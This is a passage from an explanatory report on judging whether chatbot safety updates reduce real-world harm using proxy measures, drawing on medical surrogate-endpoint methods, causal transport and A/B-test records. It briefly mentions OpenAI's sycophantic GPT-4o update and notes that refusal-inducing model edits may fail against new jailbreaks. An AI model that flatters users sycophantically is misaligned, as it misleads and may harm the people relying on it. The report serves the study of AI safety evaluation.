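3. The relevant respects are the steps by which the treatment produces the outcome, so researchers must learn those steps in the target.
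4. Researchers who know those steps in the target can work out the effect there directly.
5. The original study is therefore unusable without this knowledge and redundant with it.

Suppose a study finds that a model affects its answers and that the answers affect harm. To show that deployment works the same way, the company would have to learn that both are true there. It would then already know that the model affects harm in deployment, and would no longer need the study.

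Khosrowi follows Steel in distinguishing differences between populations by their depth. The populations may contain different mixes of people, as when deployment has fewer minors than the test. A trait may also affect risk to a different degree in each population. For example, living alone might double the risk in one country and hardly change it in another. Or a causal path may exist in only one population.

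Reweighting by age or another recorded trait corrects only for differences in the mix of people. In Khosrowi's example, extra tutoring might make schooling more effective in one place but less effective in another, where classmates stigmatise the pupils who get it. Adjusting for how many pupils have tutors could then move the prediction in the wrong direction.

### Comparing only some of the steps

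Steel's reply is that researchers don't have to learn every step of the mechanism in the target population. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) describes his method, *comparative process tracing*. Researchers first learn the whole mechanism in the population they can study. They then compare the two populations only at the stages where they are most likely to differ. Comparing late stages is often enough, because an early difference matters only if it changes a later stage.

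Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison produced by mould. It causes cancer in several animal species, though its potency varies a lot between them. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too.

Khosrowi describes the mechanism as a chain of five stages between exposure to aflatoxin and cancer, and supposes that humans and animals are most likely to differ at two of them. One of these is the last stage before cancer, which any effect of aflatoxin must pass through. If exposure changes this stage in humans too, then no earlier difference can have blocked the effect. Researchers can then conclude that aflatoxin contributes to cancer in humans without tracing the rest of the chain. Khosrowi notes that another philosopher, Julian Reiss, doubts that even this case avoids the circle.

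The method can show that a cause matters in the target, but not how much. It also works only if the supposed bottleneck is a real one. For a chatbot, the graded answer is a bottleneck only if the model has no way to hurt people that the grade misses, so the method needs the same assumption of no direct effect that a surrogate does.

Howick and colleagues doubt that researchers know mechanisms well enough to make such assumptions safely. Their leading example is CAST, a trial of heart drugs. Doctors had a plausible account of how the drugs would prevent deaths, but the drugs also set off a harmful mechanism that nobody had suspected. Howick and colleagues add that mechanisms can behave paradoxically, and that those identified in a controlled laboratory may not work the same way outside it.

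Researchers can also compare the wrong stages of a mechanism. Howick and colleagues describe a nutrition programme in Tamil Nadu, India, that reduced severe malnutrition among young children by at least a third. A similar programme in Bangladesh had little effect, although the children's biology was probably much the same. The Bangladeshi programme targeted mothers, but in rural Bangladesh men do the shopping and mothers-in-law often run the household. Families also used the extra food to replace other meals. Someone who had compared only how children's bodies use food would have expected the programme to work.

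AI researchers can examine a model's internal workings more closely than doctors can examine a patient's, but both have to extrapolate from laboratory results. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss research on editing a model's internal activity to make it refuse requests. They argue that success on the tested prompts does not justify claiming that the edit will work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Even a complete account of how a model produces an answer would not explain how that answer affects the person who reads it.

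Howick and colleagues still think researchers should use knowledge of mechanisms once they have dealt with these problems. But Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021), in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, argue that researchers can sometimes justify extrapolating an effect without that knowledge.

### Predicting the effect of something new

Khosrowi objects that Steel's aflatoxin case differs in timing from the cases policymakers usually face. People had already eaten aflatoxin and some had already developed cancer, so the task was to determine whether the aflatoxin had caused the cancer. Khosrowi calls this *attributive* extrapolation. Policymakers usually need *predictive* extrapolation, because they want to know how an intervention will affect a population that has never experienced it.

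Khosrowi gives the example of free bed nets. A trial finds that they reduce malaria if people hang them over their beds, but in some places people use them for fishing instead. Data from a new region can't show how people there will use the nets before anyone has handed them out. Researchers could hand some out to learn this, but they could then measure the effect on malaria directly and wouldn't need the original trial.

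Khosrowi suggests using other kinds of evidence. Researchers could test the insecticide on local mosquitoes, or ask residents and local experts what people would do with a net. People may answer wrongly or strategically, and their answers are unlikely to show how many cases the nets would prevent, but the answers could show that the mechanism fails at a particular step.

Releasing a new AI model also calls for predictive extrapolation, but the company starts with more information than the bed net researchers had. It can grade the new model's answers to real users' messages, and it can learn from its current users how often harm follows each kind of answer. It can't observe whether the new model's answers are as dangerous as the current model's answers with the same grades. To assess this, it could use the kind of evidence Khosrowi recommends, for example by asking clinicians to compare answers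 from the two models that received the same grade.

### What measuring a proxy makes unnecessary

The transport formula avoids part of the circle because it doesn't require outcomes from the target population. The company also doesn't need to know how the treatment changes the proxy. If the update reduces unsafe answers from 2% to 1.5% in deployment, the calculation is the same whether the cause is better training data or a new filter. Nor is an equation relating the proxy to harm needed. The formula uses the rate of harm that the study recorded at each severity, whether harm rises steadily with the severity of an answer or jumps at some threshold.

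The company still has to know where the populations might differ. It must also be correct in assuming that these differences affect the outcome only through the proxy, as S-admissibility requires. Ruling out certain arrows in the causal diagram takes less knowledge than describing the whole mechanism, but measurements of the proxy can't confirm that those arrows are absent.

Such claims are hard to defend. In *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2016) said they knew of no published case where anyone had argued convincingly that an effect would carry over only after adjusting for variables that the treatment itself changes, such as a proxy. The job-training study in Riverside may be a later example, although its support comes mainly from a prediction that turned out to be nearly right.

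### Whether a stable effect is enough

Huitfeldt and colleagues also criticize selection diagrams more broadly for treating two populations as alike only if people in each would have the same outcomes both with the treatment and without it. Researchers then have to account for every cause of the outcome that differs between the populations. Doctors have traditionally made a weaker assumption, that some measure of the effect, such as the ratio of the risk with treatment to the risk without it, is the same in both populations. Under that assumption, researchers need to account only for traits that change the size of the effect.

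Suppose a trial in one country finds that homeopathy has no effect on heart disease, and someone wants to know whether it would work in another. The countries differ in many unmeasured causes of heart disease, so a selection diagram doesn't justify applying the result to the second country. Yet almost anyone would expect homeopathy to be useless there too.

Researchers who assume a stable effect have to choose which measure of it is stable, and the choice can greatly change the answer. The chatbot update halved harm in the test. If that *ratio* is stable, the update will reduce harm in deployment from 198 cases per 100,000 conversations to 99, whereas the transport formula gave 173.5. The *difference* can't be stable, because the test's reduction in the harm rate was larger than the entire rate in deployment.

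Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson (2016), in *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes*, seek a sounder basis for choosing an effect measure. They define effects by two proportions. One is the share harmed by the treatment among people who would have been fine without it. The other is the share spared by the treatment among people who would have come to harm without it. If both shares are the same in the study population and the target population, researchers can predict the effect in the target population from its rate of harm without treatment.

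Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, respond with an example from Huitfeldt. In a Los Angeles trial of Russian roulette, 17.5% of the players die, compared with 1% of the people who don't play. In New York, where nobody plays, 5% die over the same period. The problem is to predict what share of New Yorkers would die if the mayor forced everyone to play.

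| What stays the same in New York | Predicted deaths |
|---|---|
| The ratio of the two risks (17.5 to 1) | 87.5% |
| The difference between them (16.5 percentage points) | 21.5% |
| The share of would-be survivors whom the game kills (1 in 6) | 20.8% |

Knowing how a revolver works is enough to see that the last answer is right. The game kills one in six of the people who would otherwise have lived, so the death rate in New York would be 5% + (95% × 1/6) = 20.8%.

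A simple selection diagram gives no answer, because the cities differ in what kills people and S therefore points directly to death. Cinelli and Pearl draw a more detailed diagram with two separate causes of death, poor health and bad luck in the game. S points only to poor health, since New York and Los Angeles use the same revolvers. They assume that a person dies if their health kills them or if they play and are unlucky, and that health and luck are independent. From these assumptions they derive that the game kills the same share of people who would otherwise have survived in both cities.

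The example also shows a drawback of not specifying how causes combine. Because the transport formula works for any rule of combination, an analyst who knows the actual rule can't use that knowledge in the formula.

Cinelli and Pearl's method performed well when they applied it to real trials of vitamin A for young children. They used a trial in Aceh, Indonesia, to predict the result of one in West Java, where mortality without the supplement was about four times as high. They predicted that 3.3% of the treated children would die, and 3.2% did. But the prediction's 95% interval was 2.5% to 4.4%, so its upper end was close to the 4.6% who died without treatment.

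The model assumes that all the deaths come from diseases that vitamin A can affect, such as measles and severe diarrhoea. If some children die from other causes, the derivation fails. For example, vitamin A will prevent a smaller share of deaths in a place where accidents cause more of them. The model lets readers see this problem, which they would have no warning of if they had merely assumed a stable ratio.

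Cinelli and Pearl are right that a stable effect needs an explanation. Even the homeopathy example depends on knowledge of mechanisms, because we expect the result to carry over only if we think homeopathy does nothing to anyone's heart. A trial can also find no average effect when a treatment helps some people and harms as many others, and that effect might not be zero in a population with a different mix.

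Huitfeldt and colleagues largely accept this. They say that a convincing case for stability will often need explicit assumptions about how the outcomes arise, and they designed their two proportions to express such assumptions. They are also right that, in practice, knowing how causes combine can sometimes replace measuring a long list of traits. But nobody has a rule for chatbots as reliable as the one for a six-chamber revolver.

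### When the assumptions are only roughly true

Cinelli and Pearl also show that researchers can often get a useful result from weaker assumptions. Without the assumption that Russian roulette never saves anyone's life, they can't calculate a single figure for New York, but they can show that between 16.8% and 20.8% of people would die.

Gilbert, Peng and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to surrogates in *A surrogate endpoint-based provisional approval causal roadmap, illustrated by vaccine development*. They want a cautious estimate of a treatment's effect when the surrogate is imperfect and its link to the outcome may also differ between populations.

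One example is a vaccine against Group B streptococcus, a bacterium that is a leading cause of death in young infants. Mothers would receive the vaccine during pregnancy and pass antibodies to their babies. Invasive disease affects only about 1 to 3 in 1,000 newborns, so a trial that counted cases would have to be very large, and nobody has run one. Babies with more antibodies in their umbilical cord blood get the disease much less often. In 2018, advisers to the FDA concluded that one antibody measurement was reasonably likely to predict whether a vaccine works.

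The plan combines two studies. A large observational study follows unvaccinated mothers and their babies, recording antibody levels, other traits and who gets the disease. Researchers use it to estimate a baby's risk from its antibody level and those traits. A smaller randomised trial gives mothers either the vaccine or a placebo and measures the antibodies in their babies' cord blood. The trial would probably have fewer than ten cases of disease, far too few to show directly whether the vaccine works, so researchers use the risk estimates to predict how much disease there would be in each group.

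That prediction takes two steps, and Gilbert and colleagues attach a *bias function* to each. A bias function specifies how wrong a step might be at each antibody level, among babies with the same recorded traits:

- **Transport bias** is the risk for unvaccinated babies in the observational study minus the risk for babies in the trial's placebo group. It is zero if the link carries over perfectly from one study to the other.
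- **Surrogacy bias** is the risk for babies in the vaccine group minus the risk for babies in the placebo group. It is zero if the vaccine affects disease only in ways that the antibody measurement captures.

If each bias is the same at every antibody level, the corrected risks are:

Risk with placebo = predicted risk with placebo − transport bias

Risk with vaccine = predicted risk with vaccine − transport bias + surrogacy bias

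The vaccine's *efficacy* is the percentage by which it reduces the risk. The trial is too small to estimate the biases, so researchers choose a plausible range for each. They calculate the efficacy and its 95% confidence interval for every combination of biases in those ranges, then report an interval wide enough to contain all the confidence intervals. In the example, the vaccine qualifies for approval only if the lower end of this interval is at least 30%.

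Data from the real studies were not yet available, so Gilbert and colleagues simulated them. The simulated observational study had 39,000 participants, of whom about 195 would get the disease, and the simulated trial had 6,200. They set the transport bias to zero because the two populations are similar. They chose the surrogacy bias by considering what share of the vaccine's effect the antibodies might capture. The table shows the chance that a vaccine would qualify under the simpler of their two estimation methods.

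| Share of effect assumed to be captured | Surrogacy bias allowed for, per 1,000 babies | Chance of qualifying if true efficacy is 50% | Chance of qualifying if true efficacy is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 40% | 100% |
| 83% | 0.6 | 14% | 99% |
| 67% | 1.2 | 2% | 99% |

With a generous allowance for an imperfect surrogate, a very good vaccine still almost always qualifies, but a moderately good one hardly ever does. The antibodies captured the vaccine's whole effect in these simulations, so the percentage of vaccines that qualify falls only because of the added caution.

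Even with the formula, the shape of the relation between the proxy and the risk matters in practice once a treatment pushes the proxy beyond the values in the data. In the simulations, the 90% effective vaccine raised some babies' antibodies above the levels found in unvaccinated babies, so the observational study had little or no information about their risk. The simpler method still worked because the researchers had given it the correct equation for how risk depends on antibodies. The more flexible method, which did not assume an equation, did worse. But when the researchers gave the simpler method the wrong equation in another simulation, its estimates were badly biased.

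Regulators would treat such an approval as provisional. The developer must commit to later studies that check directly whether the treatment prevents disease, according to *A Surrogate Endpoint Based Provisional Approval Causal Roadmap* (Gilbert, Peng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper.

### Bias functions in a safety evaluation

Gilbert and colleagues do not discuss AI, but their method translates readily to the chatbot example.

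| Vaccine | Chatbot |
|---|---|
| Observational study of unvaccinated mothers and babies | Follow-up of people who used the current model |
| Trial that measures antibodies | A/B test in which graders score both models' answers |
| Transport bias | With the current model, the same kind of answer leads to harm more or less often among the people followed up than among deployed users |
| Surrogacy bias | Among deployed users, the same kind of answer leads to harm more or less often when it comes from the updated model |

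With both biases at zero, the company's predictions are the same as before. Suppose it thinks deployed users might suffer up to 100 more cases per 100,000 than the people it followed up, whatever answer they get. This is a transport bias of −100. It also thinks the updated model's answers might cause up to 10 more cases than the current model's answers that received the same grades, which is a surrogacy bias of 10.

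| Transport bias | Surrogacy bias | Harm, current model | Harm, updated model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 198 | 173.5 | 12% |
| −100 | 0 | 298 | 273.5 | 8% |
| 0 | 10 | 198 | 183.5 | 7% |
| −100 | 10 | 298 | 283.5 | 5% |

The company could then claim that the update reduces harm by at least 5%, before allowing for sampling error. The transport bias changes the percentage but not the number of cases prevented, because it adds the same amount of harm under both models. Unlike the transport bias, the surrogacy bias could turn a helpful update into a harmful one, because it affects only the updated model.

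The transport bias cancels out in this way only if it is the same for every kind of answer. In the earlier example of more vulnerable users, only unsafe answers were more dangerous in deployment, so ignoring the bias understated the benefit of making those answers less common. It would also have understated the damage from an update that made them more common. A cautious company therefore has to consider separate biases for safe and unsafe answers.

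The company also has an incentive to choose narrow ranges. Gilbert and colleagues describe a partial remedy, a *tipping-point analysis*, which calculates how large a bias would have to be to overturn the conclusion. One example is the earlier result that about one extra case of harm per 4,000 answers would cancel the chatbot update's benefit in deployment. Readers can then judge whether a bias of that size is plausible.

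A bias that small is quite plausible in this example, and the company would struggle to rule it out, because detecting it takes as many conversations as measuring the update's effect on harm directly, roughly 382,000 per model. A company with enough data to exclude the bias would not need the proxy, which is a statistical form of the extrapolator's circle.

The method is more useful when the proxy improves a lot, as it did for the highly effective vaccine. At the rates in the original test, the surrogacy bias would have to be twelve times as large to cancel the benefit. To judge whether a bias that large is likely, the company could check how much the rate of harm after answers with the same grade changed from one model to the next in its earlier updates.

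## Learning the link from past experiments

A company that can't trace how a proxy leads to harm can still check how well the proxy has predicted harm before. If unsafe answers in testing and harm in deployment fell together in every earlier update that somebody followed up, the company has a reason to trust the proxy for the next update. The *trial-level association* measures how well effects on the proxy predict effects on the outcome across many experiments.

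One experiment can't establish the link between a proxy and an outcome. It yields one effect on each, and the ratio of those effects, called the relative effect, may differ in another experiment.

### One pair of effects per experiment

In the standard model, which Buyse and colleagues proposed in 2000, each trial contributes one pair of effects. For person j in experiment i, let X be 1 if the person gets the updated model and 0 if they get the current one. Then

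Z_ij = a_i + α_i X_ij + ε_ij

Y_ij = b_i + β_i X_ij + η_ij

Here a_i and b_i are the average proxy and outcome under the current model, and α_i and β_i are the update's effects on them. The last terms, ε and η, are the amounts by which a person differs from their group's average.

The *individual-level association* is the correlation between ε and η. It is strong if, among people using the same model, those who get worse answers also come to more harm. The *trial-level association* is the relation between α_i and β_i. Analysts usually report it as R², the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that the proxy results explain.

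Estimating all of this at once is often impractical. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) reports that the full model could not be fitted to either of its two data sets, even in a simplified form. The usual alternative is to estimate the two effects separately in each experiment and then fit a line through the pairs:

β_i = λ₀ + λ₁ a_i + λ₂ α_i + error

This approach doesn't need the surrogacy condition. If every past update made safe answers slightly more dangerous, the line fitted to those updates already includes that damage, and so does the prediction for the next one. The prediction fails when the direct effect on harm varies between updates in a way that can't be predicted from the proxy.

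The five invented experiments below show how this can happen. In each, the current model gives unsafe answers 10% of the time and causes 590 cases of harm per 100,000 risky conversations. Harm follows 5% of unsafe answers from every model.

| Experiment | Fall in unsafe answers | Harm after updated model's safe answers | Fall in harm | Fall in harm if safe answers had stayed at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
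| A | 2 points | 0.1% | 98 | 98 |
| B | 3 points | 0.3% | −39 | 147 |
| C | 4 points | 0.1% | 196 | 196 |
| D | 5 points | 0.4% | −40 | 245 |
| E | 6 points | 0.3% | 102 | 294 |

At the individual level, the proxy predicts harm well, since in every experiment unsafe answers are at least twelve times as likely as safe ones to precede harm. But the trial-level R² is almost exactly zero, so knowing how far an update reduced unsafe answers doesn't help to predict how far it reduced harm. Two of the five updates increased harm. In the last column, where the link between proxy and harm never changes, R² is 1.

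Health agencies give the two associations different weight. Bujkiewicz, Ciani and colleagues (2026), in *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making*, report the recommendations of a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics. They describe three levels of evidence:

| Level | Evidence | Equivalent for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
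| 1 | Effects on the proxy predict effects on the outcome across several randomised trials | Past updates that cut unsafe answers more also cut harm more |
| 2 | The proxy and the outcome are associated in individuals | People who get unsafe answers come to harm more often |
| 3 | The link is biologically plausible | Experts can explain how an unsafe answer could injure someone |

The task force treats plausibility as necessary but not sufficient. It considers trial-level evidence the most important for decisions, because a regulator wants to predict a treatment's effect on the final outcome from its effect on the surrogate. It also warns that forecasts based on individual-level evidence are especially prone to the surrogate paradox.

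Trial-level evidence may not support a proxy even when it seems close to the outcome. After treatment for rectal cancer, some patients have a complete response, meaning that the tissue surgeons remove contains no cancer. Targeted Oncology's *Rethinking Rectal Cancer End Points* reports an analysis of past studies that found no trial-level association between complete response and long-term survival.

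### The smallest improvement that predicts a benefit

Even when R² is high, a company still needs to know whether a particular improvement in the proxy is large enough to rely on. Statisticians judge this using the *surrogate threshold effect*, which Bujkiewicz and colleagues define as the smallest effect on the proxy that predicts a meaningful effect on the outcome.

Suppose that, over a long record of updates, each one-point fall in unsafe answers went with 49 fewer cases of harm per 100,000 conversations on average. Individual updates varied around this prediction with a standard deviation of 50 cases, so about 95% of them fell within 98 cases of it. A two-point fall then predicts 98 fewer cases, give or take 98. The threshold is therefore two points, because for any smaller fall the 95% range includes updates that increase harm.

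The six-point fall in the original chatbot test predicts 196 to 392 fewer cases. The half-point fall in deployment predicts between 122 fewer cases and 74 more. By this standard, the proxy would be good enough to judge the update at the test's rates of unsafe answers, but not at the rates in deployment. A company that wanted to be confident of preventing at least 98 cases would need a four-point fall.

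### Noise in the record

The effects measured in each past experiment are estimates, but the calculation above treats them as known. Errors in these estimates can make a proxy look better or worse than it is.

When the errors in the estimated effects on the proxy and the outcome are unrelated, they make the association between those effects look weaker than it is. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), which treats past launches of AI systems as trials, gives the example of a customer-support agent. The proxy is the agent's improvement on a pre-launch test, and the outcome is the increase in customer problems it resolves. The true effects have a squared correlation of 0.6, but only 80% of the variation in the measured proxy effects and 50% of the variation in the measured outcome effects is real. The company will therefore observe a squared correlation of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, and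 may discard a useful test.

Measured effects on harm would usually be noisier than that. At the chatbot's deployed rates, the update prevents 24.5 cases per 100,000 conversations. If a company followed up 100,000 conversations with each model, chance would typically shift the measured difference by about 19 cases.

Correlated errors in the measured effects on the proxy and on harm can create an association between them even when the true effects are zero. Suppose both groups in a series of experiments get the same model, so that neither the proxy nor harm is truly affected. In some experiments, one group will happen to include more people in crisis, who get more unsafe answers and come to more harm. The measured effects on the proxy and on harm will then rise and fall together across experiments, and the individual-level association will look like a trial-level one. *The Noise Is the Signal*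 (2026) lists several analyses, including work at Netflix and Google, that identify this kind of noise as a problem when choosing proxies.

Which error dominates depends on where the proxy comes from. If a company measures both the proxy and the harm in the same users, as in an A/B test, shared errors can make the proxy look better than it is. If the proxy is a laboratory test on scripted prompts, its errors are unrelated to which users ended up in which group, and noise will mostly hide a real association.

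Medical researchers have encountered bias that makes a proxy look better than it is in cancer screening, where they hoped to count late-stage diagnoses instead of deaths. *Bias in Meta-Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials* (2025) re-examined ovarian cancer trials and concluded that they provide limited information about how good this proxy is. The paper recommends fitting a line through past trials only with a method that accounts for the uncertainty in each trial's estimates. Bujkiewicz and colleagues likewise call ordinary unweighted regression unsuitable. Weighting trials by the precision of their outcome estimates isn't enough, because it still ignores errors in the estimated effects on the proxy.

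Better methods subtract the expected noise before calculating the association, but *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* shows that this correction is biased if the log contains only launches that passed an earlier test. Some of those systems passed partly by luck, so their measured improvements overstate the real ones. The log also lacks systems with bad scores, whose effects on users would have been informative. AI developers' records are likely to have this gap, since a developer tries not to release a model that fails its safety tests.

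Estimates of R² can themselves be biased. In simulations, *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026) found that three common estimates tended to be too high when the true trial-level association was weak and too low when it was strong. Including more trials brought them closer to the true value.

### Combining several proxies

A poor record for one proxy may only mean that it misses part of what the treatment does. In the table of five experiments, harm after safe answers varied because some updates made people rely on the chatbot more. Now let the company also record daily use, and suppose that it rose by 0, 20, 0, 30 and 20 minutes in experiments A to E. If every extra ten minutes leads to about 95 more cases of harm per 100,000 conversations, the company can predict

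fall in harm = 49 × (fall in unsafe answers, in points) − 95 × (extra use, in tens of minutes)

| Experiment | Predicted fall in harm | Actual fall in harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 98 |
| B | −43 | −39 |
| C | 196 | 196 |
| D | −40 | −40 |
| E | 104 | 102 |

The two proxies together predict harm almost perfectly, although unsafe answers alone predicted nothing.

This is the idea behind the *surrogate index*, which Athey and colleagues used in the Riverside job-training study. The index is a person's expected long-term outcome, given all their short-term results and their characteristics before treatment. Researchers estimate it from people whose long-term outcomes they already know, then compare its average in the new experiment's treated and control groups. In the simplest case, the difference is a weighted sum of the effects on each proxy, as in the formula above.

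The weights come from differences between people, so a hidden trait such as loneliness can bias them. The prediction also still depends on the assumptions of surrogacy and comparability.

In Riverside, the prediction improved as the researchers added more quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare:

| Quarters of data | Predicted effect on employment | Average effect so far |
|---|---|---|
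| 1 | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 2 | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 11.0 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 11.5 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 11.7 |

The true nine-year effect was 6.4 points. The programme's early benefits faded, so averaging the effect to date would have taken more than six years of data to get close to that figure. In an earlier version of the study, Athey and colleagues found that employment in any single quarter would generally have been a badly biased surrogate.

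The researchers could also use the long-term results to test the assumptions. With one quarter of data, the proxies did not capture 5.2 points of the programme's effect. With six quarters, the uncaptured effect fell to 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. But the comparability assumption failed, because employment over the nine years was about 1.1 points lower among people in Riverside than among people elsewhere with the same short-term results, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

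The prediction was accurate anyway, probably because an error of this kind mostly cancels out when it affects treated and untreated people alike. Without the surrogacy assumption, the data were compatible with anything from a fall in employment of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. Without the comparability assumption, the range was from a fall of 7.6 points to a rise of 19.4. Six quarters of data were enough only because both assumptions were close to true in this case.

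One success doesn't show that an index will work again. Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that records which short-term results matched long-term effects in which studies. An index with many entries would have trial-level evidence as well as the individual-level link used to construct it. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) formally combines the two approaches.

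### Two hundred experiments at Netflix

Technology companies run enough experiments to build their own record of this kind. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 200 Netflix A/B tests to check whether 14 days of data would have led to the same decisions as 63 days. The tests compared 1,098 versions of the company's personalisation algorithms with control versions. The outcome was a daily measure averaged over the 63 days, and the index used only early values of that measure.

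The two methods reached the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. That rate is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting "no significant effect" would have been right for about 79% of the 63-day results.

The results for launches are more informative. Of the versions that would have been launched based on the index, 79% had a significant benefit after 63 days. These launches would have included 65% of all versions with a significant benefit at that point, and none that turned out to be significantly worse than the control.

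Two features of the study favoured the index. It was based on the first 14 days of the 63-day outcome period, so it already covered more than a fifth of the period it was used to predict. Both measurements also came from the same users, so chance differences between groups would have pushed both in the same direction.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the faster test is worth its errors. Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to make up for the benefits the faster test missed, but shortening tests from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many. This reasoning suits film recommendations, where missing an improvement does little harm and later tests will find others, but not a proxy for injuries, because running more experiments doesn't help the people a bad release has hurt.

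For some outcomes, early values are also a poor guide to later ones. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects the experience of industry practitioners, lists among the difficult cases infrequent one-time events, such as travel bookings, as well as new products and radical changes to existing ones. Serious injuries from chatbots are infrequent, and a new model can be a radical change to an existing product.

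### Language models in place of people

A company that has run few experiments on people might simulate more. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) studies when a language model's responses can stand in for those of human participants. The proxy is the model's response to each version of a product, and the outcome is how people respond.

Researchers can use a language model's simulated responses to predict human responses even when the two don't match. They first collect both kinds of response to the same experiments and learn how one relates to the other, a step called *calibration*. They can then run a new experiment on the model alone and convert its responses into predicted human ones. This works under the same two assumptions as the surrogate index. The simulated response must capture the treatment's whole effect on people, and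 its relation to human behaviour must be the same in the new experiment as in the past ones.

Persson and colleagues tested the method on headlines from Upworthy, a website that ran thousands of randomised headline tests between 2013 and 2015. They selected 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other was not. Phrasing a headline as a question reduced the share of people who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. The researchers then asked a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to predict each headline's click rate ten times, and averaged its answers.

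| Method | Estimated effect (percentage points) | Share of human effect |
|---|---|---|
| Human readers | −0.116 | 100% |
| Language model, uncalibrated | −0.045 | 39% |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

The language model got the direction of the effect right but greatly understated its size. Persson and colleagues conclude that the two flexible calibration methods, random forests and boosted trees, closed the gap, because the remaining differences were within sampling error. That conclusion is generous, since the human estimate was itself imprecise and the best calibrated estimate was still about a third too small.

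In a proposed test that can expose a bad calibration, researchers set aside some past experiments and check whether the predictions for them are right on average in each group. The linear method failed this test and the flexible ones passed. Passing shows only that the calibration works for past treatments, since a new treatment may affect people in a way that the simulated responses miss.

Persson and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation, but it isn't very convincing. For a new treatment with a true effect of 0.72, the calibrated estimate was too low by 0.14. For the familiar treatment, with a true effect of 0.30, it was too high by 0.12, which is a proportionally larger error. The logical point doesn't depend on the simulation. They conclude that the assumptions are hardest to justify when testing something truly new, which is where simulated people would be most useful.

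Using simulated users to predict harm would add another surrogate. The simulated user's reaction would have to stand for a real user's reaction, which would have to stand for what happens to that person later. In *From More to Better*, Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026), researchers at companies including Netflix, OpenAI and Anthropic, describe their own disagreement over whether synthetic evidence can ever replace live experiments. They note that simulation is most attractive when real data would be risky to collect, which is also when a biased answer can do the most harm.

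### When the next treatment is of a new kind

The main objection to relying on a track record is that it may apply only to the kind of treatment that produced it. Statins, for example, lower LDL cholesterol but also reduce inflammation and stabilise deposits in arteries. Fitting a line through statin trials attributes any benefit from these other effects to the fall in cholesterol. The line can predict the benefit of another statin very well and still overestimate the benefit of a drug that only lowers cholesterol.

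The same could happen with a chatbot. Suppose the company's record comes from updates to the model's training, where each one-point fall in unsafe answers came with 49 fewer cases of harm. The company now leaves the model unchanged and adds a filter that replaces 6,000 of the 10,000 unsafe answers with a curt refusal. Based on its record, it would expect 294 fewer cases. But if 2% of the people who get the refusal come to harm, the refusals lead to 120 cases, and total harm falls by only 180 cases.

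Health agencies have had to decide whether a link learned from one treatment can be applied to another. Bujkiewicz and colleagues describe an assessment of nivolumab, a cancer immunotherapy, that relied on a link learned from trials of an older drug, interferon. They say the link may not fully apply to nivolumab, and suggest asking experts how far to adjust it and how much uncertainty to add. Several agencies, including Britain's NICE, advise against carrying a link over to other treatments at all. A link can also depend on what the drug is compared with, so one that holds in trials against a placebo may fail in trials against another active treatment.

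Hierarchical models offer a middle course between relying fully on past trials and discarding them. They estimate a separate link for each class of treatment, but let the classes inform one another more when their links are similar. They need a fairly large number of trials and at least three classes. Predictions can also still be accurate when the treatments differ somewhat. Athey and colleagues report that a single index accurately predicted how long-term effects varied between sites with different types of job-training programme.

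Netflix handles the problem by evaluating a new proxy on past tests similar to the future tests it is meant to inform. According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), the company compared a new proxy with its existing one on 123 such tests before adopting it.

Someone still has to judge which updates belong to the same class, because the track record alone doesn't determine this. Two updates belong to the same class if they affect harm in similar ways, so the judgement requires some knowledge of the mechanism. A track record reduces how much a company needs to know about why a proxy works, but the company still needs to know enough to recognise when that reason no longer applies.

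### What counts as a trial for an AI model

For an AI developer, a trial would be an experiment that randomly assigned users to two models, scored both models on the proxy and counted harm in both groups. Ordinary A/B tests rarely qualify. OpenAI's test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, compared ratings and usage but did not count injuries. At the chatbot's rates of harm in deployment, a single trial would have to follow up about 382,000 conversations per model to detect the update's effect.

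The number of possible trials is also small. A large developer releases perhaps a handful of major models a year, while Netflix could draw on 200 tests of one type of algorithm. Having so few trials makes predictions much worse. The table below uses the same line as before, 49 cases per point with a scatter of 50, but now the company has to estimate the line and the scatter from its past releases.

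| Past releases with outcome data | Margin of error for the next release | Smallest fall in unsafe answers that predicts a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±108 cases | at least 2.2 points |
| 10 | ±121 | at least 2.5 |
| 5 | ±174 | at least 3.6 |
| 3 | ±734 | at least 15 |

With three releases the proxy is useless, because a model that gives unsafe answers 10% of the time can't improve by 15 points.

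These figures assume that the releases are independent, which they are not. Successive models from one developer share training data, methods and often the same automated graders. If one model's safe answers encourage people to rely on it too much, the next model's probably will too. Kaur's correction for near-duplicate test prompts can be applied to releases as well. With a correlation of ρ between every pair, n releases are worth about

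n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

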